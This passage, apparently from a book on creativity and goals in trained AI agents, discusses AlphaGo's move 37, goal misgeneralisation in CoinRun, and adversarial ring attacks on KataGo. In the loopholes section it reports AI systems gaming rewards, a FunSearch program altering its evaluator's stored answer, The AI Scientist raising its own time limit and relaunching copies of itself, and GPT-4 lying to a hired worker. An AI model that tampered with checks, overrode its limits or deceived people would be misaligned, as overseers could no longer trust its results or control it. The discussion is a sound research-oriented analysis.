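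In the version of AlphaGo that played Fan Hui, P came from the first policy network, which was trained on human games. The second policy network was the stronger player, but Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo played better when P came from the first. They suggested that this was because human players consider a varied range of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. Reinforcement learning contributed to the search through the value network. Halina describes the version that played Lee as having one policy network trained both on human games and by reinforcement learning, so the source of P in that version is less clear. But the engineers could estimate how likely a human was to play move 37, which makes most sense if that version also contained a network that predicted human moves.

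If so, the prior counted heavily against move 37. An invented example shows how the search could choose such a move anyway. Suppose a position has only two legal moves, values run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and c is 5. Human players almost always choose move A, so its P is 0.9999, while the P of move B is 0.0001. Every simulation of A returns a value of 0, meaning an even game. The search has not tried B, so B's Q also starts at 0.

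At first the search tries only A. After 10,000 simulations the scores are

A: 0 + 5 × 0.9999 × 100 / 10,001 ≈ 0.04999

B: 0 + 5 × 0.0001 × 100 / 1 = 0.05

B is now slightly ahead, so the search tries it for the first time. Suppose the resulting value is 0.1. B's score rises to about 0.125 (0.1 for its value plus 0.025 for exploration) while A's stays near 0.05, so the search tries B again. B's exploration bonus shrinks with each visit, but as long as its average value stays at 0.1, its score remains above A's.

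After 20,000 simulations, the search has tried A and B equally often, and one more visit makes B the most visited move. A's bonus grows slowly as N rises and reaches 0.1 only after about 40,000 simulations. By then the search has tried B about 30,000 times and A only 10,000. If the search stops then, AlphaGo plays B, even though its prior gave B a probability of one in ten thousand.

If the first value had been −0.1 instead, B's score would have dropped to −0.075, and the search would have gone back to A and not tried B again until it had run nearly 200,000 simulations. If AlphaGo had only had time for 9,000 simulations, it would never have tried B. A real position has many more moves, and later simulations of a move can return different values from the first, but the search still weighs each move's prior probability against the results of simulating it.

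Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, used the published design to work out why AlphaGo valued move 37 so highly. The fast policy had learned from human games, so Bailey concluded that AlphaGo must have discovered the value of such moves in self-play and stored it in the value network. This is likely but not certain, because even human-like moves, played out to the end, might have gone well for Black from that position, although few people would have chosen to enter it.

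Bailey also argued that the move was not inevitable. Another training run might never have explored similar positions, and then the value network would not have learned to favour them. Even the same trained program searched with some randomness and might have run out of time before trying the move.

Consistent with this, Fan Hui found in the match data that AlphaGo had not been considering the move a few turns earlier and discovered it only after White played move 36. So the novelty probably had two sources. In training, AlphaGo learned to evaluate positions in ways that human players did not, and during the game, its search used those evaluations to find a move to which its prior gave a very low probability. KataGo would need much less searching to find the move, since a recent version of its network gives it a prior of about 25%, which would make it one of the first moves searched.

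### Small discoveries and new openings

Silver thinks the creativity lies in the training process as well as in particular moves. In self-play, the program tries small variations and adopts the ones that work. Each one that works is a tiny discovery, but millions of them, building on one another, can lead to ideas no human player has had. This is close to Dennett's account of invention as generate and test.

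In Silver's best example, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered and then replaced human corner sequences over 40 days of training. Go players call these sequences joseki and consider them fair to both sides. The program dropped, for example, a popular joseki involving a pincer, an attack on a stone from both sides.

AlphaGo Zero's departures from joseki are more interesting because it had first rediscovered the joseki it departed from. A beginner who ignores a joseki has usually never learned it, but AlphaGo Zero had found and used these sequences before it dropped them. It dropped them because other sequences won more games against its own latest version, which does not guarantee that they were better against anyone else. Still, it went on to win 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee, so its way of choosing sequences cannot have been badly wrong. We cannot tell from that score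 how much the new openings contributed, because it reflects play over the whole game.

Halina lists several ways besides move 37 in which AlphaGo's play went against convention. AlphaGo often left a joseki to play elsewhere before professionals considered it finished. It also used a new sequence, the "giant crawl", which places one stone after another on the second line, although a well-known proverb calls the second line "the route to defeat". If move 37 had been mere luck, AlphaGo would have been unlikely to keep finding unconventional moves that worked.

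Human players have taken up many of these ideas. Halina reports that before AlphaGo, professionals generally believed that people were approaching perfect play. Silver says that professionals now study AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences and use them in top-level games. Lanctot credits the programs' creative moves with making people better at Go, citing a 2023 paper by Shin and colleagues. Dharna and colleagues summarise that paper as finding that human players improved by breaking away from traditional strategies.

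Such an improvement could come from the programs' new ideas or from better feedback. Anyone can now put a game into a strong program and see where they went wrong, which would make people better even if the program had never produced a new idea. KataGo's main developer suspects that such feedback has helped more than any new strategy. Comparing positions where programs changed the accepted move with positions where they confirmed it could help separate the two explanations. If people improved about as much in both, better feedback would be the more likely cause. A professional who plays a move that no human had played before 2016 may have copied it from a program, but this would still be evidence that the program's idea was valuable.

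In other games too, experts have borrowed from programs, though sometimes reluctantly. Dharna and colleagues describe Libratus, a poker program that beat leading professionals in 2017. With $100 in the pot, a human player might bet between $25 and $100, or $150 if feeling adventurous, but Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000. Strong players had long avoided such "overbets" because they associated them with bad players. But they found Libratus's overbets very hard to answer, and many have since adopted the tactic.

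The Diplomacy expert Markus Zijlstra was more hesitant about Diplodocus, a program that plays a version of the game without negotiation. Playing Germany, traditionally a land power, it opened by building mainly fleets and left its western border weak. Zijlstra suspects that he would get better results on average by doing the same, but he hates the thought of throwing away a game he would otherwise have done well in. Experts may therefore overlook a strategy because they want to avoid disasters, while the program is trained only to do well on average. In such cases the program is original partly because it pursues a different goal.

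### Whether the move took insight

Halina tests AlphaGo against the standards that psychologists use for insight in animals. In one of their experiments, food hangs from a perch on a string too long for a bird to pull up in one motion. A raven in a 1995 study pecked at the string a few times, then pulled up a length, stepped on it, pulled up the next length, and repeated this without error until it had the food. Since it had not practised, it seemed to have worked out the solution in advance.

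Researchers have to be careful when judging whether an animal's behavior is creative. A crow called Betty became famous for bending a straight wire into a hook to lift a small bucket of food from a tube. Biologists later found that wild crows of her species make hooked tools naturally, so she may have been following an inherited routine. She also sometimes tried to use the unbent end of the wire.

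Halina draws two requirements for insight from this research. An insightful animal simulates the solution before acting, and it understands general properties of things, such as rigidity or weight, that it can apply to new problems. She argues that AlphaGo meets the first requirement, because its search tests moves before playing them and can reach positions that never occurred in training.

AlphaGo does not meet the second condition. In Tibetan Go, a player who occupies all four corner points earns extra points, and a Korean variant adds a wager for every ten points of the winning margin. Human Go players can usually adapt to such changes once someone explains them. AlphaGo cannot, because it has learned only the standard game on a 19-by-19 board, and its input cannot represent a new rule. Halina concludes that AlphaGo lacks the kind of insight that people and other animals have, but not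 that it lacks creativity altogether.

She credits AlphaGo with transformational creativity because she takes the conceptual space of Go to include how people think about the game, not just its rules. Go players learn through proverbs and joseki, which help them remember and reason but also make some moves hard to see. AlphaGo found good moves that these aids had obscured, and players had to change how they thought about the game. Lee said he was most surprised to learn that moves people had considered creative were conventional.

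This is a good argument that AlphaGo caused a transformation in how Go players think, but whether AlphaGo changed its own way of thinking is a separate question. AlphaGo Zero comes closer to that, since it adopted the human sequences and later replaced them, but its training never ruled out the replacements. Boden's deepest kind of surprise also concerns ideas that were impossible under the old rules, and a move with a 1 in 10,000 chance is only improbable. Halina could answer that a network trained to predict moves almost never gives any move a probability of zero, whereas a teacher's rule against fifth-line shoulder hits does exclude them.

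Other observers saw no creativity in move 37. *Leveling the Playing Field* reports that when the Washington Post asked two experts about the move, Pedro Domingos thought it was creative, while Kaplan credited clever programming. Brendan Dixon argues for Kaplan's position at more length in Mind Matters' *Why AI Appears To Create Things*. In his view, AlphaGo showed no more insight in move 37 than in its most ordinary moves, because it always chose whatever its training indicated was good. He thinks people were surprised only because nobody can predict what a complicated program will do. He credits the creative initiative to DeepMind's team, who had the idea of letting the program play against itself.

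Dixon is right that the same procedure produced every move, but the search does not always have the same effect. In an ordinary position, it mostly confirms what the policy network already suggests. At move 37, if the engineers' estimate is roughly right, it overturned the suggestion. The training on human games counted against the move, and only the self-play and the search favoured it. An observer with access to the program could measure this difference by comparing P with the final share of visits.

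The argument from a common procedure also applies to people. Lee presumably used the same brain in much the same way for his routine moves and for move 78, but that does not make move 78 routine. Dixon could reply that Lee, unlike AlphaGo, understood why his move was good. That is a fair reply, but it is close to Halina's second requirement and no longer depends on how AlphaGo selects its moves.

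The designers deserve credit for the method, but none of them could have told AlphaGo to play move 37, and Dennett gave credit for authorship to the system in which most of the design work happened. Dixon would have to show why the work done by the search and self-play does not count. Pointing out that the program is simple to describe is not enough. One DeepMind engineer called AlphaGo "really a very, very simple program", and Dean basically agrees, but we can't judge how good its discoveries are by how simple its code is.

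### A new move and a new game

Hassabis calls move 37 a glimpse of AI's potential to think outside the box, but says that "true original invention will require something more". A system would have to invent a game as deep, elegant and worthy of study as Go, not just a new strategy for playing it. Uzwyshyn's *Move 37* attributes to him a scheme with three levels. Interpolation recombines what is in the training data, extrapolation goes beyond known examples but stays within the rules, and invention creates a new framework. Move 37 is an example of extrapolation.

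The distinction is close to the objection that an agent cannot revise its measure of success. AlphaGo's reward measured whether it had won a game of Go, not whether some other game would be worth playing. An inventor of games needs a different standard, such as Uzwyshyn's that the rules should be easy to learn yet take a lifetime to master. Such elegance is hard to put into a formula. Sean Kelly made a related point when he called Go a toy domain.

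But hardly any human has invented a game as good as Go either. A test that nearly everyone fails can identify an exceptional kind of creativity, but not the ordinary kind that a strong player or a good cook may have. Hassabis does not say that machines will never pass the test. A designer could have one program propose sets of rules and another, built like AlphaZero, learn to play each game. The first program would earn reward for games with few rules in which the second kept improving for a long time. If this produced a game that people loved, the program would have invented more than a strategy for Go, but it would still have relied on the designer's idea of what makes a game deep.

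### What the list of moves leaves out

The record of this game is an ordered list of 211 moves. The same list could have come from a program that searched, one that looked up each move in an enormous table, or one that picked moves at random and got extraordinarily lucky. People rule out the last two for AlphaGo because they know how DeepMind built it and have seen it play many other games.

People also tend to read plans into a game's record. Lanctot's colleagues spent an hour or more discussing what AlphaGo intended with move 37, and Hassabis sees great foresight in how the stone helped the program a hundred moves later. Fan Hui had the program's internal data, so he could tell that AlphaGo had found the move only a moment before playing it. Without that data, he could as easily have concluded that AlphaGo had been preparing the move since the opening.

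Inferring a program's aims from its games is just as hard as inferring the aims of the two cleaning robots from their behaviour. A program that favoured stones near the centre only because such stones often went with winning in training might play much like one that aimed to win. The two programs would play differently in a position where taking the centre loses, and opponents who set out to create unfamiliar positions have beaten superhuman Go programs. Researchers have also looked for concepts inside AlphaZero, without relying on its games.

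A more modest experiment would start from the position just before move 37. Someone with the original program could run the search hundreds of times, varying the random seed, the time limit and the positions of a few nearby stones, and record how often it chose the fifth-line shoulder hit. If the program kept choosing the move after changes that didn't affect the move's value, and stopped choosing it after changes that made it bad, the choice would depend on what the move achieved rather than on how the position looked.

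## Loopholes, wrong goals and rigid failures in trained agents

We learn little about why an agent chose its moves when it wins, and often learn more when it fails. A trained agent can exploit a loophole, earning a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. When conditions change, it can skilfully pursue the wrong goal and earn little reward. It can also have a rigid weakness that lets an opponent beat it repeatedly with the same trick.

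Loopholes mainly bear on whether training selects whatever raises reward, and on whether an agent can question its measure of success. Wrong goals bear on whether the agent itself aims at reward. Rigid failures show how narrow an agent's training experience can be, even when it plays far better than any human.

### Three loopholes

In 2016 researchers at OpenAI described an agent they had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. They used the game's score as the reward and assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the agent found a lagoon where it could circle, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored about 20% more on average than human players.

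The layout of the course mattered as much as the reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the course has 100 targets worth 10 points each, and that finishing ends the game with 1,000 points. If the three targets in the lagoon return every five seconds, circling for five minutes earns 1,800 points. If they return every thirty seconds, it earns only 300, and training would favour finishing. The reward function is the same in both games, so nobody could tell from it alone whether training would produce a boat that circles or one that finishes.

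Dharna and colleagues include the boat among the 26 accounts in their collection, along with a stranger one about NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987. Martin Klissarov and colleagues wanted an agent to find the Oracle, a character several levels down among monsters and traps. To encourage the agent to explore, they rewarded it for whatever a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text) rated as progress. The agent appeared to reach the Oracle in 40% of attempts, far more often than with earlier methods.

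The agent stayed on the first level, where it hunted, killed and ate a monster called a yellow mold. Eating the mold causes hallucinations, which in NetHack change how every monster looks at each step. Often a monster next to the agent eventually looked like the Oracle. The environment checked only for the Oracle's image beside the agent, so it counted the task as done.

Eating the mold helps with the task of finding the Oracle only because of what happens afterwards. By Butlin's standard this looks like minimal agency, since training reinforced the early steps for what they led to. But nothing in the account suggests that the agent was trying to fool anyone, or that it could tell a hallucinated Oracle from a real one.

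The third case is The AI Scientist, which two members of Dharna's team helped to build. It uses language models to propose research ideas in machine learning, write and run the experiments, and report the results. Its builders limited each experiment to two hours. When one experiment ran out of time, the system edited its code to raise the limit to four hours instead of making the code faster. In another run it added a command that relaunched its own script, which then kept starting new copies of itself until it crashed.

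Programmers often raise a time limit when a script runs too long, and the model had presumably seen many examples of this in its training text. The edit may therefore have been a standard repair, made without understanding that the limit was there to restrain the system. Still, it looks more purposeful than the boat's circling, because the system changed the limit only after running into it. To apply Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention, we would need to know whether the system would still have made the edit if the experiment had been certain to finish in time.

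Other kinds of reward have loopholes too. Peter Whidden tried to make an agent explore the game *Pokémon Red* by rewarding it for every screen that differed enough from those it had already seen. The agent left the first building and stopped beside some animated water and flowers, which kept producing new screens. Whidden fixed the problem by requiring a bigger difference between screens. Schmidhuber's reward for better prediction should also avoid it if the animation is random.

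The problem also arose when people judged the agent's behavior. In another OpenAI experiment, people watched video clips and chose the one in which a robot hand came closer to grasping an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. Silver and Sutton's proposal to learn rewards from a user's satisfaction would have the same problem whenever a user could be satisfied by mistake.

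These cases fit the selection claim well, since training kept whatever raised the reward, whether or not anyone wanted it. They also show how an agent behaves when it can't revise the standard it is trained on. A person paid by the point might circle the lagoon too, but would know that this wasn't racing and could decide that racing mattered more. The boat's training contained no information about the purpose of a race beyond the score.

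The loopholes don't show whether the agents were pursuing a goal. The boat might have been pursuing points, or it might have had a habit of turning in that part of the map. The researchers could have tested this by removing the lagoon's targets, without further training, and watching whether the boat left.

### Discoveries and exploits from the same search

Dharna and colleagues argue that the optimisation behind such exploits also produces discoveries, because it cannot distinguish a brilliant insight from a clever loophole. AlphaGo and the boat are weak evidence for this, since different teams built them for different games. A single system that produces both exploits and discoveries is stronger evidence.

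In FunSearch, one such system from Google DeepMind, a language model writes short programs, an automatic evaluator runs and scores them, and the model then writes variations on the good ones. The researchers tried it on the cap set problem, which asks how many points one can choose in a high-dimensional grid without any three lying on a line. FunSearch found solutions that were new to mathematics. Some of its programs also contained symmetries that the researchers had not expected. When they restricted the search to solutions with those symmetries, it produced the largest improvement in 20 years to the known lower bound on how large such a set can be.

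Alex Novikov, a member of the team, told Dharna and colleagues that FunSearch also produced programs that cheated. One found where the evaluator stored the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed that answer to make it easier to match. This was closer to tampering with a test than to an agent revising its own measure of success, because the search kept the program for its high score, which was still the only criterion.

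In another case, a single behaviour was both a discovery and an exploit. Researchers trained an agent to control the magnetic coils that hold plasma, an extremely hot gas, inside an experimental fusion reactor. The agent amazed the physicists by keeping the plasma stable for two seconds, but it used coils meant for a different purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. According to Martin Riedmiller, who helped lead the project, the physicists agreed that the strategy was new and asked the team not to use it again. The team then successfully retrained the agent without those coils.

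A result can also seem to break the rules and turn out to be sound. The physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that assembled virtual experiments with entangled photons. He assumed that the equipment he allowed it could produce at most nine dimensions of entanglement, but the program found a way to produce ten. After several days of discussion with his supervisor, Krenn realised that it had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s that nobody had previously connected with entanglement.

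These examples support the claim that people cannot tell discoveries from exploits by score alone. In each case, they had to look at how the system got its result and compare that with what they wanted. But neither FunSearch nor Krenn's program learned by reinforcement in the strict sense, and the examples do not show that a system good at finding exploits will also be good at making discoveries. Klissarov's team suspected that their agent found the hallucination trick because it explored better than earlier agents, which would suggest that the two abilities grow together, but this is a guess about one case. The opportunity for exploits also varies by task, and it is small in Go, where the reward and the purpose are almost the same.

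The claim creates a difficulty for anyone who calls AlphaGo creative because of its process. If trial and error guided by reward made move 37 creative, it is hard to deny that circling in the lagoon was creative too, since nobody expected it and it scored well. One could deny it because circling is a poor way to race, but then the judgement depends on the value of the product. Gaut's account offers a way to avoid this difficulty by requiring a creative maker to understand the task and evaluate the result. The boat neither understood racing nor evaluated how well it raced. But AlphaGo could evaluate its moves because its reward happened to match the task, so its advantage over the boat seems partly due to luck in its designers' choice of game.

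### What a collection of surprises can show

Dharna and colleagues put out an open call on social media and in their professional networks for stories in which AI had surprised its creators, especially in ways that might seem unsafe. They also approached some researchers who had already told them a story informally. Sixteen of the accounts are new, and most of these come directly from people who did the work. The other ten come from interviews, papers, blog posts and similar public sources.

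Checking with the people involved can correct a popular story. In a well-known example from 2023, the language model GPT-4 hired a human worker to solve one of the visual puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, and lied about being a robot. The press presented this as the model's own scheme. Dharna and colleagues point out that the researchers had suggested hiring someone, supplied the account and clicked the links for the model. The model did come up with the lie, which was that it had poor eyesight. Like the popular story about the wasp, the press version left out facts that make the behavior less impressive.

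But we cannot estimate how often surprises happen from a collection of them. Researchers remember the boat that circled and forget the hundreds of agents that learned nothing unusual or failed in dull ways. Nobody knows whether the 26 accounts come from thousands of training runs or millions. Dharna and colleagues conclude that unexpected behaviour is commonplace in modern AI. They may be right, and similar tricks turn up under different methods. A simulated humanoid learned to slide along on its hips with its feet barely touching the ground, and an evolutionary search had earlier produced a six-legged robot that flipped over and moved without using its feet. However, people also choose which of these similarities to write down. To estimate a rate, researchers would have to decide in advance what counts as a loophole, train many agents on many tasks, and report all the results.

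### The coin at the end of the level

Controlled experiments have shown goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent under new conditions but pursues something other than the intended goal and earns little reward. This can happen even when the reward function is exactly right and the agent earned all the reward it should have during training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in neural-network agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

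Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. A computer generates the levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a few of them. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and touching the coin ended the level. Langosco and colleagues then tested the trained agent on levels where the coin was in a random reachable place. The agent usually ignored the coin and ran skilfully to the right-hand end.

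Such an agent can collect many coins without aiming for them, because a coin often lies on the way to the end of the level. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same problem, reports that a similar agent, trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. Langosco and colleagues made a related comparison between how often their agent missed a visible coin and how often it would have missed an invisible one. It missed the visible coin somewhat less often, so the coin may have had a little influence.

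"Run to the end" could mean running right or running to the wall. To find out which goal the agent had learned, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time.

The same agent also had a critic, which estimates the value of each situation during training, much like the V(s) that the newcomer learns for each street corner. A separate part, the actor, chooses the actions. Across 950 images from different stages of the levels, the critic's estimates rose towards the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. The estimates were highest just before the wall, but the actor ran on through it, so the two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin.

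Similar things happened in other games. A mouse trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. An agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. This result is less clearly a mistake, because "yellow thing" and "line" fitted the training equally well. The researchers would have to decide which of the two they had meant before they could say that the agent had the wrong goal.

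More varied training largely removed the problem in CoinRun. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a paper by another group, repeated the original result and found that an agent that had seen coins only in the rightmost 20% of each level still learned to collect them anywhere.

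### Whether the agent was after the reward

The CoinRun agent ran past a visible coin, even though coins had been its only source of reward. This is a direct counterexample to the claim that a trained agent must aim at reward, or at whatever the reward measures. It doesn't contradict the selection claim, because running right always raised the reward in training.

One could still claim that the agent wanted the reward but had a false belief about where to find it, since every earlier reward had been at the right-hand end. This is hard to refute because a wrong goal and a wrong belief can produce the same behaviour. The agent did not stop at the permeable wall, which is slight evidence against the claim because the reward had always been beside the wall. But one could reply that the agent believed the reward had moved further right. If we can always defend the claim by adding a new belief,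 we can't use it to predict anything. It would be more useful to say in advance what would change the agent's course. A person who wanted the coin and found nothing at the end would turn back and look for it. This agent's network kept no memory of what it had passed, so it could not search in this way.

A sceptic could instead deny that the agent aimed at anything. "Go right and jump over what is in the way" might be a rule like the ones Orseau and colleagues attributed to devices. Langosco and colleagues applied Orseau and colleagues' method to example paths for different kinds of agent in a simpler grid world. When the goal square moved and the path led efficiently to its old position, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a goal lay behind the path. When the starting point moved and a policy that had memorised one route wandered about, the probability was only 0.07. The calculation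 can separate a wrong goal from a loss of competence, but, as before, it shows only that a goal describes the movements well.

The CoinRun agent resembles the cleaning robot that kept filling glass cabinets, and an agent trained with coins in varied positions resembles the robot that changed hiding places. So whether a trained agent aims at what its reward measures depends on its training, and in CoinRun, changing 2% of the levels made a large difference.

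Langosco and colleagues compare this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet people tend to care more about food and love than about how many children they have. If the comparison is fair, it is normal for people too to pursue something other than what their training measured. This removes one reason for saying that a trained agent cannot care about anything except its reward, but it does not make the CoinRun agent more creative, since running right is neither new nor valuable.

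### How to beat a superhuman Go program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for weaknesses in KataGo by training a second program, the adversary, to beat it. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, but the adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to its internal workings. The adversary trained first against weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as it improved.

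The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's network playing without search, after training for 0.13% of the computing time used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules, which ended the game. After Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, this adversary lost all 1,000 of its next games.

Repeating the training against the patched program produced a new adversary. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new adversary lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured all of it. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%. It often detected the danger only one move before it lost the ring.

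More search made KataGo lose less often, but it still lost most games. The strength of its search depends on the number of simulations it runs per move, called visits. With no search, the patched KataGo lost all 1,048 games. With 4,096 visits, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, it lost 95.7% of 1,052 games. The original KataGo lost 72% of 50 games even with ten million visits, which would take over an hour per move on very good home equipment.

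Amateurs beat the adversary, although it beats KataGo, a program that beats professionals. Its wins therefore depend on a weakness in KataGo that ordinary players do not have.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned a general idea that he could adapt. Playing without a computer's help, he used it to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones, a start with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people have used the same idea against several other leading programs. The adversary did much worse against other programs, winning only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, because it was still predicting KataGo's replies.

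### Attempts at a defence

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's training games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. Over the next months, the original adversary almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and the adversary won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring.

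In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence after more than twice as much training, and also tested two others. A further trained adversary won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits. After the developer added examples of the new attacks, another adversary, which relied on a larger and more oblong ring, won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even at 65,536 visits. The researchers also found a trick without a ring, in which KataGo repeatedly gives away two stones for nothing. This worked in 91% of games at 512 visits, but less well when KataGo searched more.

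In their second defence, the researchers spent nine rounds training KataGo against the latest adversary and then training the adversary against the new KataGo. The final KataGo usually beat every earlier adversary, but the last adversary won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits. The researchers also trained a fresh adversary that had not played any of the intermediate versions. It too learned to attack rings, and it won 81% of games at 512 visits. Its training took less than 5% of the computing time spent on the final KataGo.

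For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues tested whether KataGo's weakness came from its convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbouring areas, none of which contains a whole ring. They trained a Go program of professional strength using a vision transformer, which does not have that restriction, but ring attacks beat it as well. They now suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays opponents with its own habits may never see the positions where those habits fail.

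These results show that each defence worked mainly against attacks like those used to train it. A human would see only slight differences between one ring and the next, and would find none much harder to defend against than another, but KataGo had to learn them almost one at a time. The results stop in 2024, so they do not establish how a current version of KataGo would do.

KataGo received the same penalty for losing a ring and then the game as for any other loss, so the reward did not cause the failure. Reward can only reinforce good play in positions that the agent meets during training, and hardly any of the positions KataGo reached in self-play contained a dangerous ring.

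The defeats are also consistent with KataGo trying to win, since a player can overlook a threat and still want to win. KataGo's estimate that it had a 99% chance of winning suggests that it misjudged the position, not that it had a different goal, and a longer search, which checks more consequences, made the error less damaging. If we take the intentional stance, we can say that it wanted to win and wrongly believed that it was winning. The defeats do count against the idea that such strong play must rest on a general understanding of Go, which AlphaGo's inability to play simple variants of the game had already made doubtful.

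### The ring and the cricket

The ring attack resembles the test in which an experimenter moves the wasp's cricket. In both, behaviour that looks intelligent in familiar conditions fails in a situation that an observer finds easy, and it fails again when the trick is repeated. KataGo's gift of two stones is even closer to the wasp's repeated inspections, because KataGo makes the same useless move several times in one game.

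Fabre only had to move a cricket by hand, though, while the ring adversary trained for the equivalent of more than 2,200 days on a single graphics processor. Professionals had also used KataGo for years without reporting the weakness. KataGo is better described as a very good player with a hidden flaw than as a fixed routine exposed by a small disturbance. It also plays better when it searches longer, whereas there is no sign that the wasps that kept repeating their routine would do better with more time.

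KataGo also adapts less well than some wasps. The Peckhams' wasp changed her behaviour on the fifth trial, but a fixed copy of KataGo cannot learn from a defeat, so it stays just as vulnerable however many games it loses. This is partly because the people who run it choose not to let it keep learning. But when the developer did retrain it, the improvement carried over poorly to new rings.

People have blind spots too, which weakens any argument that one blind spot proves a lack of understanding. Go players avoided fifth-line shoulder hits for generations, and AlphaGo Zero dropped corner sequences that experts had trusted for just as long. Nobody has tested a human the way KataGo was tested. An equivalent test would need a grandmaster who never remembered a game or became suspicious, and an opponent who could try anything for as long as they liked. That opponent might well find an absurd strategy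 that won every time.

The more telling difference is that people can correct the weakness once someone points it out. Tseng and colleagues say that people can easily tell a novice how to defend against the ring, and the same advice covers rings of other sizes and in other parts of the board. Human players also adopted AlphaGo's unfamiliar moves after seeing them in its games. Some human blind spots persist even after they are pointed out. In a familiar optical illusion, two equal lines still look unequal after a person has measured them, but that person can rely on the ruler instead. KataGo's nearest equivalent to a ruler is its search, which evaluates positions with the same network that misjudges the ring.

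## Plans and concepts found inside game-playing networks

KataGo's lost games show that its network misjudges large rings of stones, but not what the network computes when one forms. Good moves don't reveal the computation behind them either. For example, a chess program that gives up a knight and then checkmates with a rook may have worked out the checkmate before it moved the knight, or training may have taught it to give up a knight whenever the enemy king has few squares to move to. The move is the same either way, but researchers can look for the difference inside the network, because they can read and change any number it computes.

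### The case for memorised reactions

*Hector* (Paulander, 2026) calls the sceptical view the "Prodigy Problem". On this view, a network can earn high reward by memorising complicated links between its observations and actions, so it doesn't have to develop the chains of reasoning that deliberation requires.

Paulander asserts this but does not test it. The experiments compare Hector, a program built from explicit and readable parts, with small reward-trained networks in the chess endgame of king and pawn against king. Hector won 97.0% of its games and the better network won 35.9%, but each figure comes from a single run, and only Hector practised on a graded series of positions. Even a fairer comparison would not show what a stronger network contains.

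Sceptics can find better support in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. This 2025 paper reports that a network that plays without searching and is rated 2750 at standard chess drops close to amateur level at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-rank pieces before the game. The pieces move as usual, so much of the network's strength must depend on familiar arrangements. But that network learned from another engine's evaluations, not from reward. And even if a network doesn't have to look ahead, training may still favour doing so when it wins more games.

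### How researchers read and change a network

A game-playing neural network passes its input through a series of layers to produce a move. Each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers then fit a simple formula, called a probe, that uses these numbers to predict a particular fact, such as whether a king is in danger. If the probe also succeeds on new positions, the activations contain information about that fact.

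A probe's success is limited evidence that the network computes or uses a fact. The probe may be computing the fact from a copy of the board that the network merely passes along, so researchers compare it with probes fitted to the raw board or to an untrained network. The network may also carry information that doesn't affect its choices, just as engine noise can reveal a car's speed without affecting it.

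To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers alter the activations, let the network finish its calculation, and check whether its behaviour changes as the probe's reading predicts. They also try random alterations for comparison, since almost any large disturbance will change what a network does.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, probed AlphaZero's network for a broad range of human chess concepts at different stages of its training. AlphaZero learned from self-play alone, so it could not have copied these concepts from human games. One was the "bishop pair", the advantage of still having both bishops. According to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), the probes detected this concept most clearly late in training, in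 the middle to late layers.

A probe could count bishops from the board position alone. The increase in the probe's accuracy over AlphaZero's training is more informative, because the board positions stayed the same and only the network changed. This suggests that AlphaZero came to represent a concept people had also found useful, but it doesn't show that AlphaZero used that concept to choose its moves.

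For the question of creativity, it matters more whether AlphaZero has concepts that people lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for some and tried to teach them to grandmasters. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's activations, which is a list v of weights with one weight for each activation. For each concept, they looked for the list that minimised

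|v₁| + |v₂| + |v₃| + …

while still meeting conditions drawn from AlphaZero's network and its search. Minimising this sum pushes most of the weights to zero, which strips out irrelevant information. Many of the concepts concerned a sequence of moves, not just one position.

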